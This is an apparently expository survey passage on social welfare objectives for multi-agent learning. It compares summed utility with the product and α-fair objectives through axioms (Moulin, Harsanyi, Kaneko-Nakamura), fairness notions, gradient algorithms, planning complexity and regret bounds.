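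Moulin begins with the welfarist postulate, that only the agents' utilities matter when comparing outcomes. The ranking must cover every pair of outcomes, be transitive (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z), and place an outcome higher if one agent gains and nobody loses. Symmetry makes the utilities (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally good. Continuity means that small enough changes in utility can't reverse a strict ranking.

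The next requirement, independence of unconcerned agents, matters most to the argument. If an agent gets the same utility from two outcomes, the level of that utility must not affect which outcome ranks higher. Moulin points out that a designer would otherwise have to settle exactly which unconcerned agents count before making any decision.

Generalised Gini welfare, a weighted sum in which worse-off agents get larger weights, fails this requirement. Suppose there are three agents, and the weights are 3 for the worst off, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off. If agent 3's return is 20, then (4, 15, 20) scores 62 and (8, 8, 20) scores 60. If agent 3's return is 1, then (4, 15, 1) scores 26 and (8, 8, 1) scores 27. The ranking flips, although in each case agent 3 gets the same return from both options.

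With three or more agents, the only rankings left are those that add up the same increasing function g of each agent's utility. (With two agents the requirement is too weak to do this, because it only repeats that more is better for the one agent who is affected.)

Moulin then requires independence of common scale, which means that multiplying every agent's utility by the same positive number, as in a change from dollars to cents, must not change the ranking. Suppose two agents have utilities x and y. For very small changes, the first can lose g′(y)/g′(x) units per unit the second gains without lowering welfare, where g′ is the slope of g. A common change of scale must not change this rate, so it can depend only on the ratio of x to y. Apart from a constant factor, the only continuous slopes with this property are powers, g′(x) = x^(−α), which give the α-fair family.

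At this point α could still be negative, as it is for the sum of squares. The transfer principle rules out negative values because it requires a slope that never rises. This leaves every α of 0 or more, including the sum (α = 0) and the log form (α = 1). A stricter version of the principle would also exclude the sum, but only by assuming that a more equal split of a fixed total is better, which defenders of the sum deny.

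A designer who thinks each agent's zero is arbitrary should add, and one who thinks each agent's unit is arbitrary should multiply. Adding c to agent 2's utility changes the slope of its term from u^(−α) to (u + c)^(−α), which makes no difference only if α = 0 (the sum). Multiplying agent 2's utility by k multiplies the value of one more of its original units by k^(1−α), which makes no difference only if α = 1 (the product). *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality* (Sakamoto, 2021) shows more generally how severely invariance requirements restrict a welfare ranking that must also be continuous and satisfy the Pareto principle.

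Moulin doesn't think one objective suits every case. Suppose five boats are sinking, with 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 people on board, and a rescuer can reach only one. Maximising the sum of everyone's chances of survival saves the ten. Maximising the product means choosing a boat at random, with probability proportional to its number of passengers, which saves 6.8 people on average. Moulin doubts that anyone would hesitate to help the fullest boat. But if the five groups are listeners, and each group needs news from a different home town, he finds equal airtime for each group sensible, however large the groups are.

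### Adding, from choice under risk

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, supplied an argument for it. In its usual form it has three premises:

1. Each agent chooses among lotteries by expected utility.
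2. The group's preferences among lotteries also follow expected utility.
3. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

By the third premise, the group's score for a lottery is a function F of the agents' expected utilities alone. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each agent's expected utility is halfway between its expected utilities from the two, and by the second premise the group's score is also halfway between its scores for the two. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. F must therefore be linear, meaning a weighted sum of the expected utilities plus a constant. The product is not linear, because (10, 2) and (2, 10) both score 20 but their midpoint, (6, 6), scores 36.

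The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Choices among lotteries don't fix the unit of each agent's utility, so we can double agent 2's utilities and halve its weight without changing the weighted sum. Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information is available about the individuals.

To get equal weights, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing for a society while having an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that this person's expected utility is the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. The mean ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum. But the person has to judge whether being agent 1 in one outcome is better than being agent 2 in another, so the argument assumes that utilities are comparable across agents.

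Ng gives other arguments for equal weights. If observers can compare people's gains but not their levels of welfare, the ranking can't depend on where anyone's zero is set, which again leads to the sum. Another argument, from Francis Edgeworth, treats the smallest improvement a person can notice as worth the same for everybody. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, by Ng, also uses these just-noticeable steps to defend comparisons between people. The steps are of little help with robots, which don't have them unless their returns represent somebody's experience.

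A well-known objection is that the utility revealed by risky choices may not measure welfare. Suppose each agent is cautious and maximises the expected value of log w, where w is its welfare. The weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem is then a weighted sum of logarithms of welfare, so a supporter of the expected log could accept all three premises. Ng (1999) replies that the utility revealed by risky choices is the same as welfare apart from the zero point, which doesn't matter to a utilitarian comparing outcomes for a fixed set of people.

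With learning agents, part of this dispute goes away. A standard agent maximises its expected return, so it values an even chance of 2 or 0 the same as a certain 1. The first premise then holds by construction, with the return as the utility. A designer who multiplies expected returns and accepts the third premise must reject the second, as Diamond did in his example of the government's coin toss. The designer must still choose the weights, because we can't tell from the agents' behaviour whether a point for one should count as much as a point for another.

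### Multiplying, from ignoring units

Kaneko and Nakamura's 1979 theorem has four conditions. Three are also on Moulin's list: the Pareto condition (an option ranks higher if someone gains and nobody loses), anonymity (his symmetry) and continuity. The fourth, "independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality", requires that the group's ranking of two options depend only on each agent's preferences among lotteries over those options and the origin (an outcome that is worst for everyone), and not on how the options are labelled. Only rankings by the product of the agents' gains over the origin satisfy all four conditions.

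Suppose an agent's returns, measured from the origin, are 6 from option x and 3 from option y. The agent is indifferent between getting y for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance of x and a 50% chance of the origin. The 50% is the ratio 3/6, and it would be the same if the returns were 600 and 300. The agent's preferences among these lotteries therefore reveal only the ratio of its two returns. The group's ranking can use only these ratios, so it doesn't depend on the unit of any agent's returns.

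The product then follows. Going from (3, 3) to (9, 1) multiplies agent 1's return by 3 and agent 2's by 1/3, and so does going from (1, 9) to (3, 3). So if (9, 1) ranks above (3, 3), then (3, 3) must rank above (1, 9), and by transitivity (9, 1) ranks above (1, 9), which violates anonymity. Assuming that (3, 3) ranks above (9, 1) fails in the same way, so (9, 1) and (3, 3), which both have product 9, must tie.

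In this way, any outcome with two positive returns ties with the outcome that gives both agents the geometric mean of those returns, and by the Pareto condition a higher geometric mean is better. For n agents, the same argument uses all n rotations of the list of returns. This version of the argument doesn't need continuity, as long as the returns are positive and the ranking is complete.

A defender of the sum will object to the independence condition. Besides ruling out interference from third options, as its name suggests, the condition prevents the group from considering how large agent 1's gain is compared with agent 2's loss. Someone who believes the returns share a meaningful unit has no reason to accept that restriction.

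Mandal and Gan adapt the theorem to sequential decisions, in which one policy produces expected returns for several parties. They state the independence axiom directly in terms of ratios. If switching between two policies in one problem multiplies each party's return by the same factor as switching between two policies in another problem, both pairs of policies must be ranked in the same order. Their continuity axiom requires that if a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as the middle policy. The mixture is a weighted average of how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, because expected returns are linear in these frequencies but not in the action probabilities. If each state has at least four actions, any measure that satisfies their axioms is an increasing function of the product of expected returns.

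A small example shows how other objectives fail the independence axiom. There is one state with two actions, a and b. Agent 1 earns 1 from a and nothing from b, while agent 2 earns 0.25 from a and 0.75 from b. Policy P takes each action half the time, and policy Q takes action a three quarters of the time and b otherwise. The expected returns per step are (0.5, 0.5) under P and (0.75, 0.375) under Q. The example then quadruples agent 2's rewards.

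| Objective | P | Q | P, rewards quadrupled | Q, rewards quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1.125 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Generalised Gini (weights 3/4 and 1/4) | 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.281 | 1 | 1.125 |

Only the product ranks P and Q the same way both times. The minimum also fails the Pareto axiom, because it doesn't rise when only the better-off agent gains. Generalised Gini welfare satisfies that axiom if its weights are positive and decrease with rank.

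Mandal and Gan dismiss the sum because it "violates basic axioms", but it violates only one of the four, independence. The product satisfies the Pareto axiom only when all returns are positive, and their setting allows rewards of zero.

Bossert and Peters (1998), in *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice*, derive weighted versions of both objectives and trace the difference to the agents' own preferences. Their options have several attributes, such as the wage and the number of jobs in a deal between a firm and a union. If each party's utility is a sum with one term per attribute, a group that maximises a weighted sum of utilities can settle each attribute separately, because the order of adding over parties and attributes doesn't matter. If each party's utility is a product with one factor per attribute, the product objective also lets the group settle each attribute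 separately. The product therefore fits agents that score speed times accuracy better, while the sum fits agents that score speed plus accuracy.

### What a group could do with its share

Another argument for the product is based on what agents could claim for themselves. It applies to a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and each arm gives every agent some reward. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) describes a stability standard for this setting called the core. Suppose any k of the n agents may control a fraction k/n of the choices but get nothing from the rest. A policy is in the core if no such group could use its fraction to give every member at least as much as the policy does, and at least one member more.

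A policy that maximises the product of expected returns always meets this standard, if every agent can get a positive return. The percentage test implies that, for any alternative policy, the ratios of the agents' new returns to their current ones add up to at most n. If k agents could all do at least as well as before with only k/n of the choices, and one of them could do better, each of their ratios would be at least n/k and one would be higher. Those k ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible.

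The sum can fail this test even with two agents. On the shared machine, it gives agent 2 no slots, although agent 2 could get a return of 0.5 from its half. This is a real objection to the sum if the agents are two companies that bought the machine together and so have equal claims to it, but not if they are two robots with the same owner, because neither robot has a claim to the machine.

### What each objective can sacrifice

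Ng objects to the product because a tiny change for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, returns of (100, 0.001) have a product of 0.1, and returns of (51, 0.002) have a product of 0.102. The second pair therefore ranks higher under the product objective, even though agent 1 gets 49 units less and agent 2 gets only 0.001 units more.

This objection depends heavily on the zero point. If the designer sets zero one unit lower, the pairs become (101, 1.001) and (52, 1.002), and the first has almost twice the product of the second. The objection is therefore strongest where zero is a natural worst outcome and both 0.001 and 0.002 are practically nothing.

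The damage is also smaller if the agents can use shared randomness to mix the two policies. The product is then highest at about (74.5, 0.0015), so agent 1 loses about a quarter of its return instead of nearly half. The guarantee that every agent gets at least 1/n of its own maximum protects well-off agents as well as badly-off ones. With two agents, neither can lose more than half of its maximum, but with a hundred, one could lose 99%.

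The main objection to the sum is that maximising it can leave one agent with nothing for a slightly higher total, as when (100, 0) ranks above (50, 49). Moulin regards this sacrifice of a single agent as one side of the central tension between the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives, the other being that maximising the minimum can give up a great deal of total welfare to help the worst-off agent.

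No objective in the α-fair family avoids both objections. If α is below 1, cutting an agent's return to zero lowers the objective by only a finite amount, so a large enough gain for another agent outweighs it. At α = 0.5, where the objective is the sum of the square roots of the returns, (100, 0.001) beats (51, 0.002) by 10.03 to 7.19, but (100, 0) also beats (24, 24) by 10 to 9.80.

If α is 1 or more, cutting a return to zero causes an infinite loss of welfare, which rules out complete sacrifice. But the welfare gained by raising an agent's return to 0.001 then grows without limit as the starting return approaches zero. A gain of less than 0.001 can therefore outweigh any loss that leaves the other agent with a positive return. Within this family, a designer who wants to rule out complete sacrifice must accept trades of the kind Ng describes, and the logarithm is the mildest function that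 has both properties.

### Counting diminishing returns twice

Defenders of the sum can reply that utilities may already reflect how little a further unit helps someone who has plenty. Suppose two people have 81 and 1 units of some good, and each person's utility is the square root of the amount, so their utilities are 9 and 1. A little more of the good adds nine times as much utility for the poorer person, so it also adds nine times as much to the sum when it goes to them. In the log form of the product, it adds 81 times as much. If the only reason to favour the poorer person is that the good does more for them, the right figure is 9, and the logarithm counts that reason twice.

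The figure would also be 81 if utility were the amount of the good, because the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the original number. A designer who changes every agent's return from an amount to its square root makes the sum more favourable to the worse off, but doesn't change how the product ranks outcomes.

The reply fails against prioritarians, philosophers who hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off, even when utility already includes everything that is good for that person. A designer who agrees with them can use the logarithm to express this priority without counting anything twice.

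For engineered rewards, whether the logarithm double-counts customers' diminishing need depends on what a point measures. If each robot gets one point per parcel delivered to its own customers, the reward doesn't reflect that well-served customers have less need of another parcel, so the logarithm counts this only once. If the points come from customers' ratings of how much each delivery helped them, the ratings may already fall as service improves, and the logarithm would then count the effect twice. If every parcel goes to the same warehouse, it makes no difference to anyone which robot delivered it, and the sum is the natural choice.

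The designer can also test the points by asking whether the people an agent serves would trade a sure 9 points for an even chance of 18 or 0. If they are indifferent, and similar gambles give the same result, points already measure utility in Harsanyi's sense. If they would insist on much better odds, the points don't reflect some diminishing returns, which taking the logarithm could add.

Taking the logarithm of an agent's return is not redundant even when its reward already has diminishing returns within each step. If an agent's reward is the square root of the number of items it collects in a step, and it collects four items every step, it gets a reward of 2 each time. Its undiscounted return is then 200 after 100 steps and 400 after 200. The return grows at a constant rate over the run, so taking its logarithm adds diminishing returns across steps.

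### Who had a say?

All these arguments judge a policy by the returns it produces. Caiata and colleagues object that fairness also depends on whose preferences shaped the decision. In a case they cite from Lind and Tyler's work on the psychology of justice, a judge dismissed a woman's traffic ticket, but she left court angry because nobody had listened to her evidence.

Their alternative, procedural fairness, gives each of the n agents control of a 1/n share of the probability of choosing an arm, which can be assigned only to that agent's favourite arm or arms. They show that this can conflict with maximising the product, using an example with two agents and two arms. Arm 1 gives the agents returns of (1, 0) and arm 2 gives (0.99, 1). If the learner picks arm 2 with probability p, the product is p − 0.01p², which is highest at p = 1. Maximising either the product or the sum therefore means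 always picking agent 2's favourite arm and never agent 1's.

The procedurally fair policy picks each arm half the time, for returns of (0.995, 0.5). Agent 1 gains 0.005 and agent 2 loses 0.5, which is as lopsided as the trades Ng criticizes. Defending this policy requires believing that agent 1's say has value beyond the return it brings. Caiata and colleagues believe this, and treat the loss of efficiency as a necessary result of representation, not as a defect.

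To find such a policy, they maximise the product of the agents' decision shares instead of their returns. An agent's decision share is the probability that the learner picks one of that agent's favourite arms. If each agent has a single favourite, this is Moulin's radio problem, and the policy picks each arm with probability proportional to the number of agents who like it best.

Caiata and colleagues compared the policies on 7,776 artificial problems with known average rewards, so the results don't depend on how well an algorithm learns the objectives. They scored each policy by the fraction of the agents' equal shares that it could assign to their favourite arms. The sum scored 0.78 on average, the product of returns 0.82 and the procedurally fair policy, by design, 1. The procedurally fair policy achieved 97% of the highest total return on average. On a problem built from 50 people's real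 rankings of four options, the sum scored 0.38 and the product 0.76, and the procedurally fair policy achieved 90% of the highest total return.

They also report little loss of equality, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1. A high score is weak evidence of equal returns, because the measure squares the differences between them. For two agents, a gap of 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.01, and even the policy that maximises the sum averaged 0.97.

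A more serious difficulty is that decision shares ignore compromises. Suppose two agents face three arms, with returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.95). The procedurally fair policy splits its choices between the first two arms and gives each agent 0.5, although both would prefer it to choose the third arm every time. Maximizing either the sum or the product leads to the third arm. Caiata and colleagues rule out such compromises deliberately, by analogy with a vote that counts only towards a voter's first choice. But agents that really had an equal say could agree to choose the third arm.

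## How are the two objectives optimised, and what does the product cost?

The sum is the easier objective to optimise because it equals the expected return from one combined reward, r_1 + … + r_n, and most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single expected return. A central controller that picks every agent's action can therefore treat the game as a single-agent problem, and agents that pick their own actions become a team with one common reward.

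Two difficulties remain for both the sum and the product. Seven agents with five actions each have 78,125 joint actions in every state, so a central controller quickly runs out of time or memory. Separate agents don't need to list the joint actions, but each learns from a combined reward that depends mostly on what the others did, so it may need many trials to detect the effect of its own action.

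### Weights that follow the returns

A learning agent usually stores its policy as a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient of V_i, written ∇V_i, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises agent i's expected return fastest. For the sum objective, the learner follows

∇V_1 + … + ∇V_n.

The slope of log V_i is 1/V_i, so for the log form the learner follows

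∇V_1/V_1 + … + ∇V_n/V_n.

At returns of (9, 1), this gives agent 2 nine times the weight of agent 1. At that point the learner is maximising a weighted sum, but the weights must be updated as the returns change.

Suppose agent 1 has 60% of the slots on the shared machine and the returns are (1.8, 0.4). In the log form, one more slot is worth 3/1.8 ≈ 1.67 if agent 1 gets it and 1/0.4 = 2.5 if agent 2 does. A learner that kept the weights fixed at 1/1.8 and 1/0.4 and optimised fully would give agent 2 every slot, making agent 1's return zero and its weight infinite. A learner that moves a few slots at a time and recalculates the weights settles at an equal split, where one more slot is worth 2 in the log form whichever agent gets it.

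### The fair advantage function

In their work on altruism, Xu and colleagues turn this gradient into actor-critic algorithms, in which an "actor" is the policy being trained and a "critic" is a learned estimate of expected return. The advantage A_j(s, a) is how much higher agent j's expected return would be if the agents took joint action a in state s than if they simply followed their current policies. Standard algorithms make actions with positive advantages more likely. When every agent maximises the full log form, Xu and colleagues replace the ordinary advantage with a "fair advantage",

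A_1(s, a)/V_1(s_0) + … + A_n(s, a)/V_n(s_0),

where s_0 is the state in which the episode began. For partly altruistic agents, each agent multiplies the other agents' terms by β.

Suppose the returns are (9, 1), and an action would raise agent 1's return by 2 and lower agent 2's by 0.5. The advantages add up to 1.5, so a learner that maximises the sum makes the action more likely. The fair advantage is 2/9 − 0.5 ≈ −0.28, so a learner that maximises the log form makes it less likely.

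The denominators stay fixed throughout an episode because they measure the return expected from its start. Xu and colleagues use random starting positions in their experiments, and their objective takes the logarithm for each starting position before averaging over positions. As a side effect, an agent that starts in a bad place gets extra weight in that episode, even if it starts in good places just as often as the others.

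The log form's fair advantage also requires a separate estimate of every agent's return, whereas one critic for the combined reward is enough for the sum. Xu and colleagues give each agent its own actor and critic, and each actor's update uses the advantages and values of all the agents.

Xu and colleagues' gradient formula is exact when the advantages and returns are exact. One of their algorithms uses the formula directly. Another inserts the fair advantage into PPO, a method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. They acknowledge that they have not proved that this substitution improves the objective at each step or that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium.

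### Updating one agent at a time

Xu and colleagues give such a proof for an idealised algorithm in their α-fair framework, published later in 2026. The algorithm maximises the α-fair objective with the small positive offset ν, so it weights agent i's advantage by 1/(ν + V_i)^α.

The method is a form of trust-region learning. It uses the states that the old policy visits to estimate how much a new policy would gain, so the estimate is reliable only when the two policies are similar. Xu and colleagues prove that the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus a constant C times the divergence between the policies (a measure of how much their action probabilities differ). Maximising this lower bound can't make the objective worse, because the bound is zero when the policy stays the same.

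Agents that update at the same time could still interfere with each other. Suppose two robots wait at opposite ends of a narrow aisle. Either would help the group by driving through while the other waits, but if both update on the assumption that the other will wait, both drive in and block the aisle. Xu and colleagues therefore have the agents update one at a time, in a random order drawn each round. Each agent improves its policy given the new policies of the agents before it. The fair advantage of a joint action splits exactly into one term for each agent in this order, so the individual improvements add up to an improvement for the group.

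The resulting guarantee is that the objective never falls from one round to the next, its value converges, and every joint policy that the process keeps returning to is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which all agents share the group objective. This does not guarantee that the agents find the best joint policy. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both choose B, 1 each if both choose A, and 0.1 each if they choose differently. They can remain stuck at A, because either agent would lower the product by switching alone.

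The proof assumes exact advantages, a finite number of states and actions, bounded positive rewards, agents that see the full state, and policies that give every action at least some minimum probability. With two agents, γ = 0.99, a largest advantage of 1 and ν = 1, the constant C is about 159,000 for the log form and 79,000 for the sum. For the log form, a policy change with a divergence of only 0.001 therefore has a penalty of about 159, and would need an estimated gain that large to guarantee an improvement. The practical versions replace this penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence or with PPO's method, and they estimate the advantages from samples, so the proof doesn't cover them directly.

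### Dividing by an estimate

An agent's weight is the reciprocal of its estimated return, so it can be wrong on average even when the estimate is right on average. Suppose agent 2's true return is 1, and its critic's estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The correct weight is 1, but the average weight is (2 + 0.67)/2 = 1.33, a third too high. If agent 1's true return is 9 and its critic's errors are the same size, its average weight is only 0.3% too high. On average, agent 2's improvements then count about 12 times as much as agent 1's, instead of 9 times.

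More updates with the same critic don't remove this bias, but a more accurate critic reduces it. Halving agent 2's error to 0.25 cuts the bias from 33% to 7%. The sum's gradient doesn't have this bias because it involves no division.

Division also makes the updates noisier. If the return estimates are off by up to 0.5 in either direction, agent 2's weight can range from 0.67 to 2, while agent 1's ranges only from 0.105 to 0.118. The agent with the lowest return therefore has the largest and least reliable weight. A critic that learns slowly adds another error. If agent 2's return has risen from 1 to 3 but its critic's estimate is still 1, agent 2's weight is three times what it should be.

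Larger values of α make this worse. At α = 2, the same errors make agent 2's weight jump between 0.44 and 4. Xu and colleagues saw performance drop markedly for α above 1, which they attribute to the objective's dependence on the worst learners. If those agents explore badly or get stuck, the gradients become volatile. Making smaller policy changes only partly solved the problem.

Optimising the expected log of returns avoids the division. An episode's score is log G_1 + … + log G_n, which the learner can calculate from that episode alone, so ordinary policy-gradient methods can give unbiased gradient estimates as long as every return is positive. This objective is harder to optimise by planning.

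### Planning with a known model

Suppose a central controller knows the rewards and transition probabilities, and an episode lasts H steps without discounting. Let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the agents are in state s at step h and take joint action a. Agent i's expected return is then the sum of q_h(s, a) r_i(s, a) over all steps, states and joint actions, which is linear in q. Mandal and Gan write the product objective as the program

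maximise Σ_i log( Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a q_h(s, a) r_i(s, a) )

subject to

Σ_a q_1(s, a) = ρ(s) for every state s,

Σ_a q_(h+1)(s, a) = Σ_s′ Σ_a′ q_h(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every s and every h < H,

q_h(s, a) ≥ 0,

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after joint action a′ in s′. The equations ensure that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. To recover the policy, the controller divides q_h(s, a) by the total for all joint actions in s at step h.

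The logarithm of a linear function is concave and the constraints are linear, so every local maximum of this program is global and standard solvers can find it. Without the logarithms, the program is linear and maximises the sum. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the feasible set, which here corresponds to a policy that never randomises. With the logarithms, the best solution may lie between corners, as the even split on the shared machine does.

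The program works because a central controller can coordinate the agents' random choices. In the opera and football example, where the payoffs are (2, 1) and (1, 2), it puts probability 1/2 on each shared outing and gets a product of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the agents randomise separately, the product has two peaks of 2, one at each shared outing, and drops to 0.56 when each agent picks either outing with probability 1/2. Gradient learners with separate policies will usually converge to one of these peaks. Much of the practical difficulty of the log form comes from decentralisation, which can also trap learners that optimise the sum.

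### Fairness within each episode

Planning for the expected log or the expected geometric mean is hard even for a central controller. Fan and colleagues prove this using the problem of dividing indivisible goods among people to maximise the geometric mean of their utilities, which was already known to be hard. They turn each good into a state. In state j the agent has one action for each person, and choosing person i gives that person a reward equal to the value they place on good j. The environment then moves on to the next good. By the end of an episode every good has been allocated, so a good policy produces a good division.

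Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division in every case, so none can do so for the best policy either. This result is about the expected geometric mean, but because the environment is deterministic, the same single division also maximises the expected log.

Planning is easier when returns are averaged over chance before taking the log, because the planner can then use fractions of a good and doesn't have to search through the divisions that keep every good whole. For example, two users might each value three goods at 5, 4 and 4. The best division of whole goods gives one user the first good and the other user the rest, for a product of 5 × 8 = 40. If a coin toss decides who gets each good, each user expects 6.5, and the product of expected returns is 42.25.

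Fan and colleagues responded in 2023 with a heuristic, Welfare Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with the estimated future return from each action in each state. In Welfare Q-learning, each entry is a list with one estimate per user, and the agent repeats three steps:

1. It adds each action's estimated future rewards to the rewards accumulated so far, with appropriate discounting, and usually picks the action whose totals have the highest welfare. (Occasionally it picks at random in order to explore.)
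2. In the next state, it finds the action whose future rewards have the highest welfare on their own.
3. It moves the table entry for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimates for the action found in step 2.

Step 2 ignores accumulated rewards, so the table's values can be based on choices that the agent won't make. In the earlier choice between (1, 1) and (10, 0), the table passes (1, 1) back even if the agent's accumulated rewards would lead it to choose (10, 0). Fan and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that the policy is optimal.

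They claim that the table always converges, but their proof has a gap. The proof requires each update to bring any two tables closer together. Suppose one table lists two actions as (1, 4.01) and (4, 1), and another lists them as (1, 4) and (4.01, 1). Corresponding entries differ by at most 0.01, but the first table passes back (1, 4.01) and the second passes back (4.01, 1), which are far apart. Convergence may still be common in practice.

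In the experiments, a simulated taxi served several routes, and a second agent gathered gold, gems and swords. Welfare Q-learning had the highest average geometric mean in both tasks. The other methods included the best fixed weighted sum found by search, and a policy that switched between serving each user alone, at a regular interval also chosen by search. In the taxi task, no fixed weights produced rewards on every route. The switching policy came close to Welfare Q-learning in that task but did worse at gathering resources. Welfare Q-learning took longer to converge as the number of routes grew.

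Peng and colleagues (2025) later developed a planning method that works backwards from the final step. Accumulated rewards can take an enormous number of values, so the method rounds them down to a grid. If small changes in rewards cause only small changes in welfare, a fine enough grid guarantees a policy as close to optimal as the designer likes. The plain logarithm fails this condition near zero, so their worked example uses log(1 + G_i).

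The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions but exponential in the number of users. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 and a grid spacing of 1, the algorithm needs about 10,000 grid points per state for two users and about 10 billion for five. The guarantee requires a finer spacing, and therefore more points.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with a spacing of 1 on a taxi task with a 15 × 15 grid. With two passenger queues, its geometric mean was 7.56, against 5.34 for Welfare Q-learning. With five queues the scores were 2.31 and 1.18, and a fixed weighted sum scored zero in both cases. The comparison favours the planner, because it was given the environment's rules while Welfare Q-learning had to learn them. The planner's results also depended on how the objective was coded. With three queues it scored 5.00 on the geometric mean but only 3.31 on a power mean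 of order 0.001, which is almost the same function. A simple switching policy scored 3.46 on that power mean.

### One optimum, three step sizes

The three forms of the product objective select the same joint policy, and their gradients point in the same direction but differ in length. The gradient of the geometric mean is the log form's gradient multiplied by the geometric mean divided by n, and the gradient of the product is the log form's gradient multiplied by the product itself. The table gives these factors for two agents whose behaviour is the same in every row but whose reward units change between rows.

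| Returns | Log form | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (9, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 9 |
| (90, 10) | 1 | 15 | 900 |

The log form's gradient doesn't depend on the units, because changing them scales ∇V_i and V_i by the same factor, so a step size that works in one row works in all of them. A single step size for the product would be far too small in the first row or far too large in the last. With ten agents, a change of units that makes every return ten times larger multiplies the product's gradient by ten billion.

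If two agents both have returns of 40, the gradient of the product's log form has the same direction as the sum's gradient and one fortieth of its length. An experimenter who compares the two objectives using the same step size therefore also changes the speed of learning, unless the algorithm rescales its gradients automatically.

### Regret with a fixed set of options

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the total value that a learner loses because it doesn't know the best policy in advance. If F is the objective, π* is the best policy and π_t is the policy used in round t, the regret after T rounds is

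[F(π*) − F(π_1)] + … + [F(π*) − F(π_T)].

When regret grows in proportion to √T, the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the learner needs four times as many rounds to halve it. The average loss need not shrink if regret grows in proportion to T.

*Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) studies the product objective. In each round, the learner chooses probabilities for K options, draws one option, and observes the reward, between 0 and 1, that it gives each agent. The value of the chosen probabilities is the product of the agents' expected rewards. The paper's best algorithm rates each option as highly as the data plausibly allow, which leads it to try options with little data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, as it does with a single agent.

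The proof relies on the fact that, for numbers between 0 and 1, two products differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding factors. If the learner's estimate of each of ten agents' expected rewards is off by 0.01, its estimate of the product is therefore off by at most 0.1. The same bound holds for the sum.

The geometric mean lacks this protection because it is so steep near zero. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* proves that the best achievable regret in the same setting grows as T^((n−1)/n), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows by what factor the number of rounds must grow to halve each learner's guaranteed average loss.

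| Agents | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,024 |

The cases behind these slow rates are extreme. Nine agents get a reward of 1 from every option. The tenth gets a reward from only one option, and its expected value is K/T, or 0.00001 with ten options and a million rounds. A learner that tried every option equally often would expect to see one reward for the tenth agent in all million rounds, so we can hardly expect it to find the right option in time. Choosing any other option lowers the geometric mean by 0.32 per round and the product by 0.00001.

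The product's better rate is therefore partly an effect of scale. If the best policy gives each of ten agents 0.5, its product is about 0.001, so even a learner that always gives some agent nothing has an average regret of only about 0.001, which a designer could mistake for success. Converting a guarantee for the product into one for the geometric mean gives an even slower rate than the one in the table.

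Taking logarithms doesn't avoid the problem. Hossain and colleagues point out that a regret bound for the log form doesn't imply the bound they want for the product, and that the logarithm of a reward falls without limit as the reward approaches zero. The 2024 algorithm reaches the best rate for the geometric mean by using a margin of error that shrinks when an estimated reward is small. The smaller margin is justified because rewards between 0 and 1 can't vary much if their average is close to zero.

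The difference from the sum is sharper when rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round and the learner sees only the rewards of the option it drew. The sum still allows √T regret, but *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* proves that for both the product and the geometric mean, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Suppose two options give (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learner tosses a coin between them. The expected rewards have a product of 0.25, but the rewards the learner sees always multiply to zero, although their sum is correct on average. If the learner can see what every option would have given, √T regret becomes possible for the geometric mean.

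### Regret over longer episodes

Mandal and Gan study regret when each round is an episode of H steps. Their learner keeps a set of models that fit its data, finds the model and policy with the highest welfare, follows that policy for an episode and then updates the set. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret for the product is at most about

n H^(n+1) S √(AT),

and they prove that some exponential growth in n is unavoidable. For the minimum the bound is about H² S √(AT), which doesn't depend on the number of agents.

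The exponential growth mostly reflects the units. Each return can be as large as H, so the product can be as large as H^n. With 100 steps, that is 10,000 for two agents and 10 billion for five. Dividing every return by H divides the product by H^n, and the bound falls to n H S √(AT), which grows only in proportion to n. The same proof gives the sum a bound of n H² S √(AT), which also becomes n H S √(AT) when the returns are divided by H, so the two objectives have the same guarantee on this scale.

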